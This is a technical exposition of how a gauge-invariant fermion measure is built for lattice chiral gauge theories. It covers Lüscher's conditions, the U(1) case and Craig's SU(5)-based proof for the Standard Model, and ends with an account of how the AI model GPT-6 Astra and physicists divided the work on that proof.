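Suppose we add a second state that is always the complex conjugate of the first. Its return phase is $e^{+i\Omega/2}$, which cancels the first state's phase around every loop. Multiplying $v$ by $e^{i\alpha}$ multiplies $v^*$ by $e^{-i\alpha}$, so the product of the two differentials does not depend on the choice of phase. The pair has a smooth measure over the whole sphere, and its measure term is zero.

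A small change brings the example closer to the lattice problem. Let the partner respond to a slightly distorted field direction, with angle $\theta'$ in place of $\theta$ but with the same poles. The return phases no longer cancel around each loop. A measure term that matches what remains is

$$\tfrac12(\cos\theta-\cos\theta')$$

per unit of longitude. It vanishes at both poles, so it is smooth everywhere. The obstruction has gone, but the measure term is no longer zero.

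The return phase around a very small loop defines a curvature. In the spin example, this curvature is $-\tfrac12\sin\theta$ and integrates to $-2\pi$ over the sphere. In a lattice gauge theory, closed surfaces in the space of admissible gauge fields replace the sphere. Kadoh and Kikukawa (2007), in *A simple construction of fermion measure term*, state that in U(1) theories the curvature integrated over any closed surface is $2\pi$ times an integer, and that a smooth measure exists only if all these integers are zero. Lüscher writes in *Abelian chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance* that Neuberger's *Geometrical aspects of chiral anomalies in the overlap* contains an explicit example of an anomalous set of fermions whose phase cannot be made consistent.

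The curvatures of different fermions add. Lüscher found that, for smooth gauge fields, the total is proportional to the sums over charges that measure the anomaly. One generation of the Standard Model does not consist of conjugate pairs, but the contributions of its quarks and leptons to these sums still cancel. On a lattice, this leaves a remainder that resembles the mismatch with the distorted partner, and the measure current has to compensate for it.

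### Lüscher's conditions

Which currents are acceptable? Lüscher chose his requirements with the continuum limit in mind. Physicists expect this limit not to depend on the details of the lattice, provided that the lattice theory is local and keeps the important symmetries. His conditions on the measure current are:

1. It depends smoothly on the link variables, for every admissible gauge field. The field equations come from varying the gauge field inside the path integral, a step that fails if the fermion integral has jumps or kinks.
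2. It is exponentially local. A change of a link at distance $d$ affects it by at most $Ce^{-\lambda d}$, with the same constants for every lattice size. The range $1/\lambda$ is a fixed number of lattice spacings and shrinks to nothing in physical units as the grid becomes finer, so the measure term acts like a local addition to the action.
3. It is gauge covariant: a gauge transformation changes the matrix $j_\mu(x)=\sum_aj^a_\mu(x)T^a$ into $g(x)\,j_\mu(x)\,g(x)^{-1}$. The response of the measure then does not depend on the choice of axes.
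4. Its covariant divergence equals the lattice anomaly at every site. This makes the fermion integral gauge-invariant.
5. It satisfies the integrability condition, reproducing the return phase around every closed loop of admissible gauge fields. This guarantees that the current comes from an actual measure.

He also required the current to behave as an axial vector under rotations and reflections of the lattice, which removes some of the remaining freedom.

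The fourth condition follows from a small gauge transformation with parameters $\omega^a(x)$. The formula for $\delta_\eta\log Z_F$ then becomes

$$\delta\log Z_F=i\sum_{x,a}\omega^a(x)\Bigl\{\mathcal A^a(x)-\sum_\mu(\nabla^*_\mu j_\mu)^a(x)\Bigr\}.$$

The divergence compares the current leaving a site with the current arriving there, after the link variables have carried both to the same axes. If $y$ is the neighbor of $x$ one step back along direction $\mu$, and $U_{xy}$ again carries color vectors from $y$ to $x$, then

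$$(\nabla^*_\mu j_\mu)(x)=j_\mu(x)-U_{xy}\,j_\mu(y)\,U_{yx}.$$

The lattice anomaly is

$$\mathcal A^a(x)=\tfrac i2\,\mathrm{tr}\{\gamma_5R(T^a)D(x,x)\},$$

where $R(T^a)$ is the generator as it acts on the fermions and $D(x,x)$ is the part of the overlap operator that connects a site to itself. Since the $\omega^a(x)$ are arbitrary, the curly bracket has to vanish at every site. Invariance under large gauge transformations follows, because on a lattice one can build each of them from small steps.

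For a smooth gauge field on a fine grid, the anomaly reduces to the familiar continuum expression, proportional to two powers of the field strength and to the charge sums

$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(t_a\,t_b\,t_c+t_a\,t_c\,t_b\bigr),\qquad t_a=R(T^a).$$

If these sums are not zero, no local current can cancel the anomaly. In the limit of a fine grid, the current would have to be a gauge-covariant axial vector built from three powers of the gauge potential and its derivatives, and no such expression exists. Lüscher showed that if the sums are zero, $j=0$ is the only sensible choice in this limit. The measure current therefore corrects for effects at the scale of the grid. But most fields in the path integral are rough at that scale, so the correction has to be right for them too.

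Such short-distance violations of gauge symmetry may not disappear in the continuum limit. Lüscher's review *Chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance* warns that without exact symmetry, the gauge degrees of freedom, which only describe the choice of axes, may not decouple from the physics. Many earlier lattice proposals failed for this reason.

The integrability condition extends the spin example to many states. Let $P_t$ be the chiral projector along a path of gauge fields, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The transport operator $Q_t$ starts as the identity and obeys

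$$\partial_tQ_t=[\partial_tP_t,P_t]\,Q_t .$$

It carries allowed states to allowed states, turning them within the allowed space as little as possible. For a closed loop $\gamma$ the condition is

$$\exp\Bigl(i\oint_\gamma\mathfrak L\Bigr)=\det(1-P_0+P_0Q_1).$$

The right-hand side is the return phase. It depends only on the projectors, so it is the same for every choice of measure.

Lüscher proved that a current with this property determines a measure. One picks a reference gauge field and a basis of allowed states there. To get a basis at any other field, one transports the first basis along a path to that field and multiplies one of its members by $\exp(-i\int\mathfrak L)$. Two paths to the same field form a closed loop, and by the integrability condition the two resulting bases differ by a matrix of determinant 1, so they define the same measure. Each connected piece of the space of admissible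 fields needs its own starting basis, because no path leads from one piece to another. These separate choices give rise to the constant phases that Craig's theorem leaves free.

For small loops the condition becomes an equation between curvatures,

$$\delta_\eta\mathfrak L_\zeta-\delta_\zeta\mathfrak L_\eta+\mathfrak L_{[\eta,\zeta]}=i\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\hat P_-[\delta_\eta\hat P_-,\delta_\zeta\hat P_-]\},$$

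for changes $\eta$ and $\zeta$ that do not themselves depend on the gauge field. This equation settles every loop that one can shrink to a point without leaving the admissible fields. A loop that winds around a hole in the space of fields can still have the wrong phase. Lüscher suspected that global anomalies enter here.

### The solution for U(1)

Lüscher met all these conditions for U(1) theories whose charges satisfy $\sum_\alpha e_\alpha^3=0$. One of his examples has eight left-handed fermions of charge 1 and one of charge −2. He began on an infinite lattice with an exact classification of what the anomaly can be. It always has two parts,

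$$\mathcal A=\gamma\,q+\partial^*k .$$

The first is a constant $\gamma$ times $q$, where $q$ is a sum of products of two nearby plaquette angles from planes that share no direction. The second is the divergence of a gauge-invariant local current $k$. Each fermion contributes to $\gamma$ in proportion to the cube of its charge, with one power from each of the two plaquette angles and one from the coupling to the gauge transformation. When the cubes add up to zero, $\gamma$ vanishes and the whole anomaly is the divergence of a local current at any lattice spacing, as the fourth condition requires.

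Integrability took a second idea. On the infinite lattice an admissible U(1) field has the form $U=e^{iA_\mu}$, with a potential $A_\mu$ whose differences give the plaquette angles. Scaling the potential to $tA_\mu$ scales every plaquette angle by $t$, so the field stays admissible while $t$ goes from 1 to 0. Do the same for a neighboring gauge field, and the two paths enclose a narrow strip in the space of fields. The curvature integrated over the strip is

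$$i\int_0^1dt\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\hat P_-[\partial_t\hat P_-,\delta_\eta\hat P_-]\},$$

and Lüscher took this as the first part of the measure term. As the gauge field runs around a closed loop, the strips join into a surface that fills the loop, and the curvature over that surface gives the return phase. This part is not gauge-invariant, because the potential is not unique. A second part, built from $A_\mu$ and the local current of the anomaly, restores gauge invariance and gives the right divergence. It is the derivative of a single function of the potential, so it leaves the curvature unchanged.

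On a finite periodic lattice, the space of fields has holes. The magnetic flux through each plane of the lattice is a multiple of $2\pi$, which divides the admissible fields into disconnected sectors. Each nonempty sector is a many-dimensional torus times a space without holes. The infinite-lattice formula is slightly wrong on a finite lattice, with an error that decreases exponentially with the lattice's size. Lüscher used the quantization from the spin example to show that he could correct the formula. The curvature of the error, integrated over any two-dimensional torus in the space of fields, is a multiple of $2\pi$. On a large enough lattice, the integral is smaller than $2\pi$ in magnitude, so it is zero and a smooth correction exists.

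The loops that wind around the torus add no further restriction in the sector without magnetic flux. In the other sectors, Lüscher's proof requires an even number of fermions for each odd absolute value of the charge, and he did not know whether this requirement was fundamental. The Standard Model's hypercharges happen to satisfy it. When they are multiplied by six, the only odd values in a generation are 1, which six states have, and −3, which two states have. His theorem therefore covers hypercharge by itself.

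Lüscher thought the result was mainly of theoretical interest, because the formulas on a finite lattice were too indirect for numerical work. Kadoh and Kikukawa later replaced his two-step construction with a closed formula on the finite lattice, which contains a single integral over an interpolation parameter like the one above.

### Why the method fails for the strong and weak forces

For a nonabelian group the components of the potential do not commute, and the field strength is $F=dA+A\wedge A$. The first term contains derivatives of the potential and the second its commutators. Scaling the potential by $t$ gives

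$$F_t=t\,dA+t^2A\wedge A,$$

a formula that Aoyama and Kikukawa use in its component form. Take a field with $F=0$ at $t=1$, so that $A\wedge A=-dA$. Along the way to zero its field strength is $t(1-t)\,dA$, which reaches $dA/4$ at $t=1/2$. Since $dA$ can be as large as one likes, a field with no field strength at all can leave the admissible domain.

The same thing happens on a single plaquette. Suppose its four links, in order, are the SU(2) matrices $i\sigma_1$, $i\sigma_2$, $1$ and $i\sigma_3$. Their product is 1, so the plaquette is admissible. Each of the three nontrivial links is a rotation $e^{i\pi\sigma_k/2}$. Halving the angles turns them into $(1+i\sigma_k)/\sqrt2$, and the product becomes $(1+i\sigma_2)/\sqrt2$. Its distance from the identity is about 0.77, but Neuberger's bound guarantees that the overlap operator is well defined only up to about 0.05. A better choice of axes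 would help for this field, but the construction needs one rule that works smoothly for every admissible field.

The classification of the anomaly is also missing. Lüscher reduced the fourth condition and the curvature equation to a single problem in six dimensions, four of them on the lattice and two continuous. From the chiral projector he built a local quantity whose total does not change under local deformations of the gauge field. If this quantity is the divergence of a gauge-invariant local current, a measure current with the right divergence and curvature exists. For anomaly-free fermions, he could show that it is such a divergence order by order in the lattice spacing. A proof at fixed spacing would require a complete classification of such quantities for nonabelian lattice fields, which nobody had. Loops that cannot shrink to a point were a separate difficulty, because the space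 of admissible nonabelian fields has a more complicated shape than a torus.

### Partial results before 2026

Perturbation theory avoids most of these problems because it needs only gauge fields close to the trivial one. Lüscher's *Lattice regularization of chiral gauge theories to all orders of perturbation theory* constructs the measure current as a power series in the coupling for any compact gauge group and any anomaly-free set of fermions. Hiroshi Suzuki had already solved the underlying anomaly problem to all orders by a more complicated method. Lüscher's current adds interactions among five or more gauge particles, and gauge symmetry is exact at every order for any lattice spacing. The result does not cover fields far from the trivial one, and Lüscher explicitly left global anomalies aside.

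In *Real Representation in Chiral Gauge Theories on the Lattice*, Suzuki found a complete nonperturbative solution for fermions in a real representation, one whose generators can all be real matrices. He paired each basis state $v$ with $B^{-1}v^*$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix acting on the spin. Any two bases made of such pairs differ by a symplectic matrix. Symplectic matrices always have determinant 1, so the two bases define the same measure. As with the spin and its conjugate, the measure term vanishes, and there is no global obstruction in any connected piece of the space of fields.

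This does not help with the Standard Model, whose left-handed fermions form a complex representation, meaning that their conjugates are a different set of particles. It may fail even for a pseudoreal representation, which is equivalent to its conjugate but cannot be made real. The standard example is the SU(2) doublet. In the pseudoreal case, the analogous pairing relates bases by real orthogonal matrices, whose determinant can be either $+1$ or $-1$. Suzuki notes that earlier work had shown that no globally consistent measure exists for pseudoreal SU(2) representations. This is the lattice form of the anomaly that rules out an odd number of left-handed doublets.

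Aoyama and Kikukawa tried to obtain the phase from a lattice version of the eta-invariant, a number computed from the spectrum of a five-dimensional Dirac operator. Their formula applies to nonabelian groups, but it uses a path of gauge fields in the fifth dimension. At nonzero lattice spacing they could not guarantee that the phase was independent of the path, so integrability remained open.

The electroweak theory, with gauge group SU(2)×U(1), was more tractable because SU(2) has no local anomaly of its own. According to Suzuki, a nonperturbative measure term was known by 2000, at least on the infinite lattice. Craig reports that Kadoh and Kikukawa later constructed the measure on sufficiently large finite lattices, but only for fields without hypercharge magnetic flux. The electroweak theory also does not include the SU(3) gauge field of the strong force.

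Kikukawa also proposed a measure for the 16-component spinor of Spin(10), a larger group. This spinor holds one Standard Model generation plus a right-handed neutrino, and the measure would have covered all three forces at once. It is gauge invariant by construction, but Kikukawa did not establish that it is smooth and local for general admissible fields. Craig's measure for SU(5) has both properties.

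## From local consistency to a measure for the Standard Model

Craig's measure current is an infinite sum of terms, each comparing the allowed fermion states on two successive lattices, the second three times finer than the first. The gauge fields on the finer lattices are samples of one reconstructed connection, a smooth continuum gauge field built from the original link variables. Craig proves that the sum converges to a current that meets the first four of Lüscher's conditions and has the right curvature, so it matches the return phase around every very small loop of gauge fields. The integrability condition requires this match for every closed loop of any size.

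### Why small loops are not enough

For a closed loop $\gamma$ of admissible fields, let $\mathcal T[\gamma]$ be the return phase and let

$$W[\gamma]=\exp\Bigl(i\oint_\gamma\mathfrak L\Bigr)$$

be the phase that the measure term assigns to the loop. Deforming the loop a little changes both phases, each by its curvature integrated over the thin strip between the old loop and the new one. Since the curvatures are equal, the ratio $W/\mathcal T$ stays the same. A loop that can shrink to a point therefore has ratio 1, because both phases are 1 for a loop that goes nowhere. But if the loop winds around a hole in the space of admissible fields, the curvature condition only makes the ratio equal for all loops that wind in the same way. The common value could be any phase.

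A circle is the simplest space with a hole. Suppose that the return phase around it is 1 and that the measure term is a constant $c$ per radian. No small loop on a circle encloses an area, so the curvature condition holds for every $c$. But one trip around the circle gives $W=e^{2\pi ic}$, which equals the return phase only if $c$ is a whole number.

A single left-handed SU(2) doublet has this problem. Suzuki's pairing relates its bases by real orthogonal matrices, so the return phase is always $+1$ or $-1$. Because the phase cannot change gradually, the curvature vanishes and a measure current of zero passes the local test. Yet the return phase is $-1$ for some loops. This is the global anomaly that excludes an odd number of doublets, and no calculation with small loops would reveal it.

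### Passing the problem to a finer lattice

Each of Craig's comparison terms, $B_0,B_1,\dots$, accounts for the ratio between the return phases on two successive lattices. When one multiplies the ratios for the first $n$ steps, all the intermediate phases cancel:

$$\exp\Bigl(i\oint_\gamma(B_0+\dots+B_{n-1})\Bigr)=\frac{\mathcal T[\gamma]}{\mathcal T[\gamma_h]},\qquad h=3^{-n}.$$

Here $\gamma_h$ is the loop that the sampled gauge fields trace out on the lattice of spacing $h$, in units of the original spacing. The identity is exact at every $n$, whether or not the loop can shrink. As $n$ grows, the left-hand side approaches $W[\gamma]$, so full integrability follows if $\mathcal T[\gamma_h]$ tends to 1.

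This is expected because the continuum theory has no global anomaly for these fermions. But that does not prove it, since the number of sites that contribute to the phase grows as $h^{-4}$ even as the plaquettes approach the identity on finer lattices. Craig proves the limit directly from the lattice operators. Witten describes parts of the construction as new proofs, from scratch, of facts already known about chiral fermions in the continuum.

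### An auxiliary connection with paired fermions

The proof handles one loop at a time, parametrized by $t$. For every $t$ and every point of the four-dimensional spacetime torus, the reconstruction gives a five-dimensional complex space of color vectors. Since $t$ acts as a fifth coordinate, these color spaces form a family over a five-dimensional space. The family may be twisted, in which case five color axes cannot be chosen smoothly everywhere.

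However, two axes can always be chosen. A color vector has five complex components, or ten real ones. A smoothly varying vector vanishes only where all ten are zero, and there are only five coordinates to adjust. A typical vector field therefore has no zeros and can be scaled to unit length everywhere, which gives the first axis. The colors orthogonal to it form a four-dimensional complex space. A vector there has eight real components, which is still more than five, so a second axis can be chosen in the same way.

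To help calculate a phase, Craig introduces an auxiliary connection that holds these two axes fixed and rotates only the remaining three colors, by SU(3) matrices. This SU(3) need not be the gauge group of the strong force, and the auxiliary connection never enters the measure.

Its advantage is what happens to the fifteen fermions. The states of the $\mathbf{10}$ are antisymmetric pairs of the five colors, and those of the $\bar{\mathbf 5}$ are the conjugates of single colors:

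| SU(5) multiplet | Colors involved | Behavior under the auxiliary SU(3) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{10}$ | two rotating | one antitriplet |
| $\mathbf{10}$ | one rotating, one fixed | two triplets |
| $\mathbf{10}$ | two fixed | one singlet |
| $\bar{\mathbf 5}$ | one rotating | one antitriplet |
| $\bar{\mathbf 5}$ | one fixed | two singlets |

The total is two triplets, two antitriplets and three singlets. Every charged fermion has a partner with the conjugate charge. No such pairing is possible for the true SU(5) connection, because $\mathbf{10}\oplus\bar{\mathbf 5}$ is a complex representation.

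Complex conjugation of the colors exchanges triplets with antitriplets, and doing it twice changes nothing. There is a similar conjugation for spin, but doing that one twice multiplies the field by $-1$. Together they form an operation $J$ with $J^2=-1$. It is antiunitary: it preserves lengths and turns every complex number into its conjugate. Suppose that the transport around the loop respects the pairing. The operator $Q$ that describes the whole trip then commutes with $J$, and $Qv=\lambda v$ implies

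$$QJv=JQv=\bar\lambda\,Jv .$$

The state $Jv$ is never a multiple of $v$. Antiunitarity gives $(a,b)=(Jb,Ja)$ for any two states, so

$$(v,Jv)=(J^2v,Jv)=-(v,Jv)=0 .$$

The eigenvalues therefore come in pairs $\lambda,\bar\lambda$, and since $|\lambda|=1$, each pair contributes a factor of $\lambda\bar\lambda=1$ to the determinant. An eigenvalue of $-1$ also occurs an even number of times, so the return phase is exactly $+1$.

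The argument depends on the sign of $J^2$. If $J^2$ were $+1$, $v$ and $Jv$ could be the same state, a single eigenvalue $-1$ could occur, and the determinant could be $-1$. The SU(2) doublet has $J^2 = +1$ because its color conjugation squares to $-1$, which cancels the $-1$ from spin.

To compare fermion states at different points of the loop, one writes them as lists of numbers in chosen color bases. These bases come from the true connection and can turn relative to the auxiliary connection as $t$ increases, in which case ordinary transport of the numbers would break the pairing. The proof therefore includes the turning of the bases in the transport, obtains $+1$, and must then remove the extra turning.

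### The way back to the true connection

Write $\nabla^0$ for the reconstructed connection and $\nabla^1$ for the auxiliary one. A straight line joins them:

$$\nabla^r=\nabla^0+r\,(\nabla^1-\nabla^0),\qquad 0\le r\le1 .$$

As $r$ and $t$ vary, they sweep out a cylinder with the true loop along one edge and the auxiliary loop along the other. The true loop does not have to shrink, and it may wind around any number of holes.

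Interpolating gauge potentials causes no problem here, although it is the step that kept Lüscher's U(1) argument from working for nonabelian groups. The cylinder is fixed and smooth, so its field strength is bounded, and a plaquette sampled at spacing $h$ differs from the identity by at most a constant times $h^2$. Every field on the cylinder is therefore admissible on a fine enough lattice, even if its samples at the original spacing would not be.

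Going back across the cylinder gives

$$\mathcal T[\gamma_h]=\exp\Bigl(-i\int\!\!\int\kappa_h\,dr\,dt-i\int m_h\,dt\Bigr).$$

The term $\kappa_h$ is the curvature of the projectors on the cylinder, and $m_h$ removes the turning of the color bases. Craig proves that

$$|\kappa_h|\le C\,h^2,\qquad |m_h|\le C\,h^4 .$$

The powers of $h$ come from anomaly cancellation. Both terms are sums over lattice sites of traces over color, and when the cubic anomaly cancels, every contribution with fewer than five color generators drops out. The curvature contains two generators, one for each direction on the cylinder, so the background field must supply at least three more. Each of these brings a factor of $h^2$, so a single site contributes at most $h^6$, and summing over about $h^{-4}$ sites gives $h^2$. The term $m_h$ contains one generator, so the field must supply at least four more, which gives at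 most $h^8$ per site and $h^4$ in total. Refining the lattice by a factor of three therefore lowers the curvature bound by a factor of 9 and the $m_h$ bound by a factor of 81.

The constant $C$ can vary from loop to loop and may be large for complicated ones. But the limit is exactly 1 for any given loop, so $W[\gamma]=\mathcal T[\gamma]$ holds exactly on the original lattice.

### Carrying one measure to every gauge field

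Lüscher's reconstruction now turns the current into a measure. Let $w_l$ be the basis of allowed states at the reference field $U_0$, $\varphi_0$ the starting phase there, and $Q$ the transport operator along any path from $U_0$ to $U$. In terms of whatever basis $v_k$ one prefers at $U$, the phase of the fermion measure is

$$e^{i\varphi_v(U)}=e^{i\varphi_0}\;\exp\Bigl(-i\int_{U_0}^{U}\mathfrak L\Bigr)\;\det\bigl[(v_k,\,Q\,w_l)\bigr].$$

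Changing the path multiplies the determinant by $\mathcal T$ and the exponential by $1/W$, both evaluated on the loop formed by the old and new paths, and these factors now cancel.

Gauge invariance follows from the divergence condition, as before. Only transformations that leave the gauge field unchanged need a separate check. For example, multiplying every color vector by $e^{2\pi i/5}$ changes no link variable but multiplies the fermion fields by phases. If it also changed the phase of the measure, the same gauge field would have two different measures. This cannot happen, because the small steps that build up the transformation carry the gauge field around a closed loop, and integrability guarantees that the measure returns to its original value.

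None of these steps uses the inverse of the overlap operator, so the result also holds where that operator has zero modes and where the numbers of allowed fermion and antifermion states differ.

### The constant phases and theta angles

The theorem does not relate the starting phases $\varphi_0$ of different disconnected pieces of the space of admissible fields, although their differences can be observable. Continuum gauge theory has a similar freedom. Instantons carry a whole number $k$, the instanton number, and one may weight the fields of each $k$ by a phase $c_k$. Physics restricts the choice through cluster decomposition, the principle that experiments far apart do not influence each other. A field with $k$ instantons in one region and $l$ in a distant one has total number $k+l$, but it must also have the product of the two separate weights:

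$$c_{k+l}=c_k\,c_l\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_k=e^{ik\theta}.$$

An infinite list of phases reduces to a single number, the theta angle. In the strong force, a nonzero theta would generally give the neutron an electric dipole moment, which experiments have not found. Craig expects similar arguments to constrain the phases of his measure but leaves that work for later. The measure current transforms correctly under reflections of the lattice, but a careless choice of constant phases could still break this discrete symmetry in the full theory.

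Witten shows that cluster decomposition is not always sufficient. On a spacetime torus it works for gauge groups that are simply connected, meaning that every loop within the group can shrink to a point. For a group such as SU($N$)/$\mathbb Z_N$, the instanton number can be a fraction, and the fractional part is a property of the whole torus. It cannot be confined to a distant region, so the argument above does not apply to it. Witten instead picks a reference field for each basic topological type and assigns a phase to it directly. These phases are theta angles, some continuous and some limited to a finite set of values. Every version of the Standard Model's gauge group contains the circle of hypercharge phases, so none is simply connected. Fixing the constants for the Standard Model will therefore probably take more than cluster decomposition.

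### From SU(5) to the Standard Model

A link variable of the Standard Model consists of an SU(3) matrix $g_3$ for the strong force, an SU(2) matrix $g_2$ for the weak force and a hypercharge phase $z$. The map

$$\phi(g_3,g_2,z)=\begin{pmatrix}z^{-2}g_3&0\\0&z^3g_2\end{pmatrix}$$

turns it into a five-by-five matrix with determinant $z^{-6}z^{6}=1$, an element of SU(5). The measure for a Standard Model gauge field is simply the SU(5) measure evaluated on the image of that field.

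The map also determines what the fifteen fermions are. The three upper colors have hypercharge $-2$ and the two lower ones $+3$, again multiplied by six, and the charges of a pair add:

| Source in SU(5) | Standard Model fermion | States | Hypercharge × 6 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $\mathbf{10}$: two upper colors | Up antiquark | 3 | $-2-2=-4$ |
| $\mathbf{10}$: one upper, one lower | Quark pair | 6 | $-2+3=1$ |
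| $\mathbf{10}$: two lower colors | Positron | 1 | $3+3=6$ |
| $\bar{\mathbf 5}$: conjugate of an upper color | Down antiquark | 3 | $2$ |
| $\bar{\mathbf 5}$: conjugate of a lower color | Lepton pair | 2 | $-3$ |

This is exactly one generation. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow noticed the fit in 1974 and proposed that SU(5) is the true gauge group of nature, with extra gauge particles that would make protons decay. Craig's construction does not assume that SU(5) is the true gauge group. Its path integral runs only over Standard Model links, without the extra gauge fields of SU(5).

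The properties required of the measure carry over from SU(5) to the Standard Model. A closed loop of Standard Model fields maps to a closed loop of SU(5) fields with the same return phase, so integrability holds. The map acts on each link separately, which preserves locality. The auxiliary connection may leave the Standard Model subgroup, but it was used only to prove an identity that is already established. For three generations, the measure is the product of three such measures, and their currents add. A right-handed neutrino, if there is one, has no gauge charge, so it contributes no phase that depends on the gauge field.

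The four versions of the gauge group arise because $\phi$ sends six different elements to the identity. They are the powers of

$$c=\bigl(e^{2\pi i/3},\,-1,\,e^{\pi i/3}\bigr).$$

On the quark pair, for instance, $c$ acts as $e^{2\pi i/3}\cdot(-1)\cdot e^{\pi i/3}=1$. Since $c$ has no effect on any known particle, one may treat all six elements as the identity, or only three of them, or two, or just the identity itself. This gives the groups

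$$[SU(3)\times SU(2)\times U(1)]/\mathbb Z_q,\qquad q=1,2,3,6 .$$

They agree to all orders of perturbation theory but differ in the magnetic fluxes they allow, and nobody knows which one nature uses.

For $q<6$ the admissibility condition needs an adjustment. Suppose $q=1$ and a plaquette equals $c$. Its image in SU(5) is the identity, so it would pass a test of the image alone, even though it is far from the identity in the gauge group. Craig adds a sixth diagonal entry, $z^q$, to the matrix used in the test. In this example the entry is $e^{\pi i/3}$, at distance 1 from the number 1, so the plaquette fails. The extra entry does not correspond to any fermion.

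The restricted theorem holds in every piece of the admissible space, including those with hypercharge magnetic flux, which Kadoh and Kikukawa had to exclude from their electroweak measure. For $q>1$, the theorem also covers twisted fields that have no counterpart in the plain product group.

### The Higgs field and fermion masses

The theorem covers gauge fields and massless fermions, but not the Higgs field or the Yukawa couplings, the terms that join the Higgs field to the fermions and give quarks and charged leptons their masses. In *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions*, Hsu (2026) points out that Craig does not reconstruct scalar fields such as the Higgs, and adds the Higgs field and Yukawa couplings to his own version.

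The omission looks more like unfinished work than an obstacle. A scalar field on a lattice has no doubling problem. A Yukawa coupling would add a term to the fermion action, but this should leave the measure intact, because the measure depends only on the chiral projectors, which contain no field other than the gauge field. Still, a complete lattice definition of the Standard Model has to specify the scalar and Yukawa terms.

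### Which other theories the theorem covers

The argument uses only two facts about the fermions, so Craig extends it to SU($N$) theories with other fermion content. The cubic gauge anomaly must cancel,

$$\mathrm{tr}\,R(X)\{R(Y),R(Z)\}=0$$

for all generators $X,Y,Z$, where $R$ includes every left-handed fermion and the braces stand for $R(Y)R(Z)+R(Z)R(Y)$. This supplies the cancellations that make the current converge.

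The other condition concerns pairing. For general $N$ the auxiliary connection rotates only two colors, with SU(2) matrices, and holds the other $N-2$ axes fixed. Under this SU(2) the fermions fall into multiplets with isospin $0,\tfrac12,1,\tfrac32,\dots$, and each half-integer isospin must occur an even number of times. Color conjugation squares to $-1$ on these multiplets, as it does for the doublet. With two copies $v$ and $w$ of the same multiplet, and $C$ for its conjugation, one can instead use

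$$(v,w)\;\to\;(Cw,\,-Cv),$$

which squares to $+1$. The proof then proceeds as before. The fermions $\mathbf{10}\oplus\bar{\mathbf 5}$ contain four doublets and seven singlets, so they satisfy this condition too.

Many chiral theories qualify. For fermions whose states have one or two color indices, cancellation of the cubic anomaly already guarantees an even number of doublets, as in SU(3) with a $\mathbf 6$ and seven copies of $\bar{\mathbf 3}$, or SU(5) with a $\mathbf{15}$ and nine copies of $\bar{\mathbf 5}$. Two copies of any multiplet that satisfies the cubic condition also qualify. For SU(2), the theorem covers exactly the real representations that Suzuki had already solved. A map into SU($N$) can also provide a measure for other compact groups, as it does for the Standard Model.

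For $N\ge3$, one can check both conditions by counting charges. For the *cubic test*, the first three colors have charges $1,1,-2$ and any others have charge 0, and the cubes of the charges of all the fermions must add up to zero. For the *pairing test*, the first two colors have charges $1,-1$ and all others have charge 0, and each odd charge must belong to an even number of states.

Take SU(3) with a $\mathbf{10}$ and 27 copies of $\bar{\mathbf 3}$. This $\mathbf{10}$ is a different representation from the one in SU(5). Its states are symmetric combinations of three colors. In the cubic test, four of them have charge 3, three have charge 0, two have charge $-3$ and one has charge $-6$. The cubes add up to

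$$4\cdot27-2\cdot27-216=-162 .$$

Each $\bar{\mathbf 3}$ has charges $-1,-1,2$, whose cubes add up to 6, and $27\cdot6=162$. The theory passes.

The theory fails the pairing test because it has only one state of charge 3, and the test requires an even number. That state is made of three copies of the first color; the $\bar{\mathbf 3}$ multiplets have only charges $1$, $-1$ and $0$. In terms of isospin, the theory has 28 doublets, which pair up, and a single multiplet of isospin $\tfrac32$, which has no partner.

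Nothing is known to be wrong with this theory. According to Witten's analysis, an SU(3) theory has no anomaly beyond the usual ones, and even in SU(2) a single multiplet of isospin $\tfrac32$ does not have the global anomaly that a single doublet has. Without a partner for that multiplet, Craig's argument cannot exclude a return phase of $-1$, but another argument might. Craig does not claim that the pairing condition is necessary, and Witten's alternative construction works for every anomaly-free representation.

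## How GPT-6 Astra and the physicists produced and checked the proof

The preprint runs to almost 120 pages, and Nathaniel Craig is its only named author. He lists three affiliations: the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, the physics department at Santa Barbara, and OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra is not on the title page. Journals and preprint servers generally do not accept a model as an author, because an author has to answer for the contents. In the acknowledgments, however, Craig calls Astra "essential to this result" and credits it with leading the final proof. Together with the summary of his blog post in Newsroom America, the acknowledgments give this division of labor:

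| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Strategy of refining the lattice | Craig |
| Method for carrying a gauge field to finer lattices | Astra |
| Proof that the comparisons between lattices converge | Astra |
| Detailed proof | Astra in the lead, after several rounds with Craig and outside experts |
| Questions throughout the project | Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir |
| Comments on the manuscript | Andreas Kronfeld |
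| Text of the preprint | Craig, partly by extensively rewriting Astra's version of the proof |
| Choice of tests | Craig and colleagues |
| Carrying out the tests and writing up some of them | Astra |

### What Astra added to Craig's strategy

Craig wanted to extend Lüscher's U(1) result by refining the lattice, but he had not been able to prove that this worked in every case required. An early difficulty is that a lattice gauge field carries color vectors only along existing edges, while a finer lattice has new sites and edges. Its link variables have to come from the old ones by a rule that is smooth, local and independent of the choice of axes. For instance, giving each third of an old edge the cube root of its link matrix would not be smooth, because the root jumps when an eigenvalue of the matrix passes through $-1$, and single links of an admissible field can take any value.

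According to Newsroom America, Astra suggested the right way to do this. In the preprint, the finer links all come from one reconstructed connection, a smooth continuum gauge field built from the original links in three steps:

1. Around any point $y$ of spacetime, at most 256 sites of the original lattice contribute, with smooth weights that add up to one. To compare the colors at two of these sites, one multiplies the links along short paths between them. Each path finishes its steps in one direction before starting on the next. One then averages over the 24 possible orders of the directions and turns the average back into a unitary matrix of determinant 1. No path has more than twelve links.
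2. If every plaquette were the identity, all these routes would agree, and the nearby sites would define a single five-dimensional color space at $y$. For an admissible field the routes nearly agree. A spectral projection, which replaces eigenvalues close to 1 by exactly 1 and those close to 0 by exactly 0, turns the near agreement into an exact color space.
3. Differentiating a color vector from point to point and projecting the result back into these spaces gives a connection. Removing its trace part makes it an SU(5) connection.

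Transport along an edge of length $h$ then gives a link variable of the finer lattice. The finer plaquettes differ from the identity by at most a constant times $\varepsilon h^2$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the original plaquettes differ from the identity. The constant is the same at every level because each finer lattice samples the same connection.

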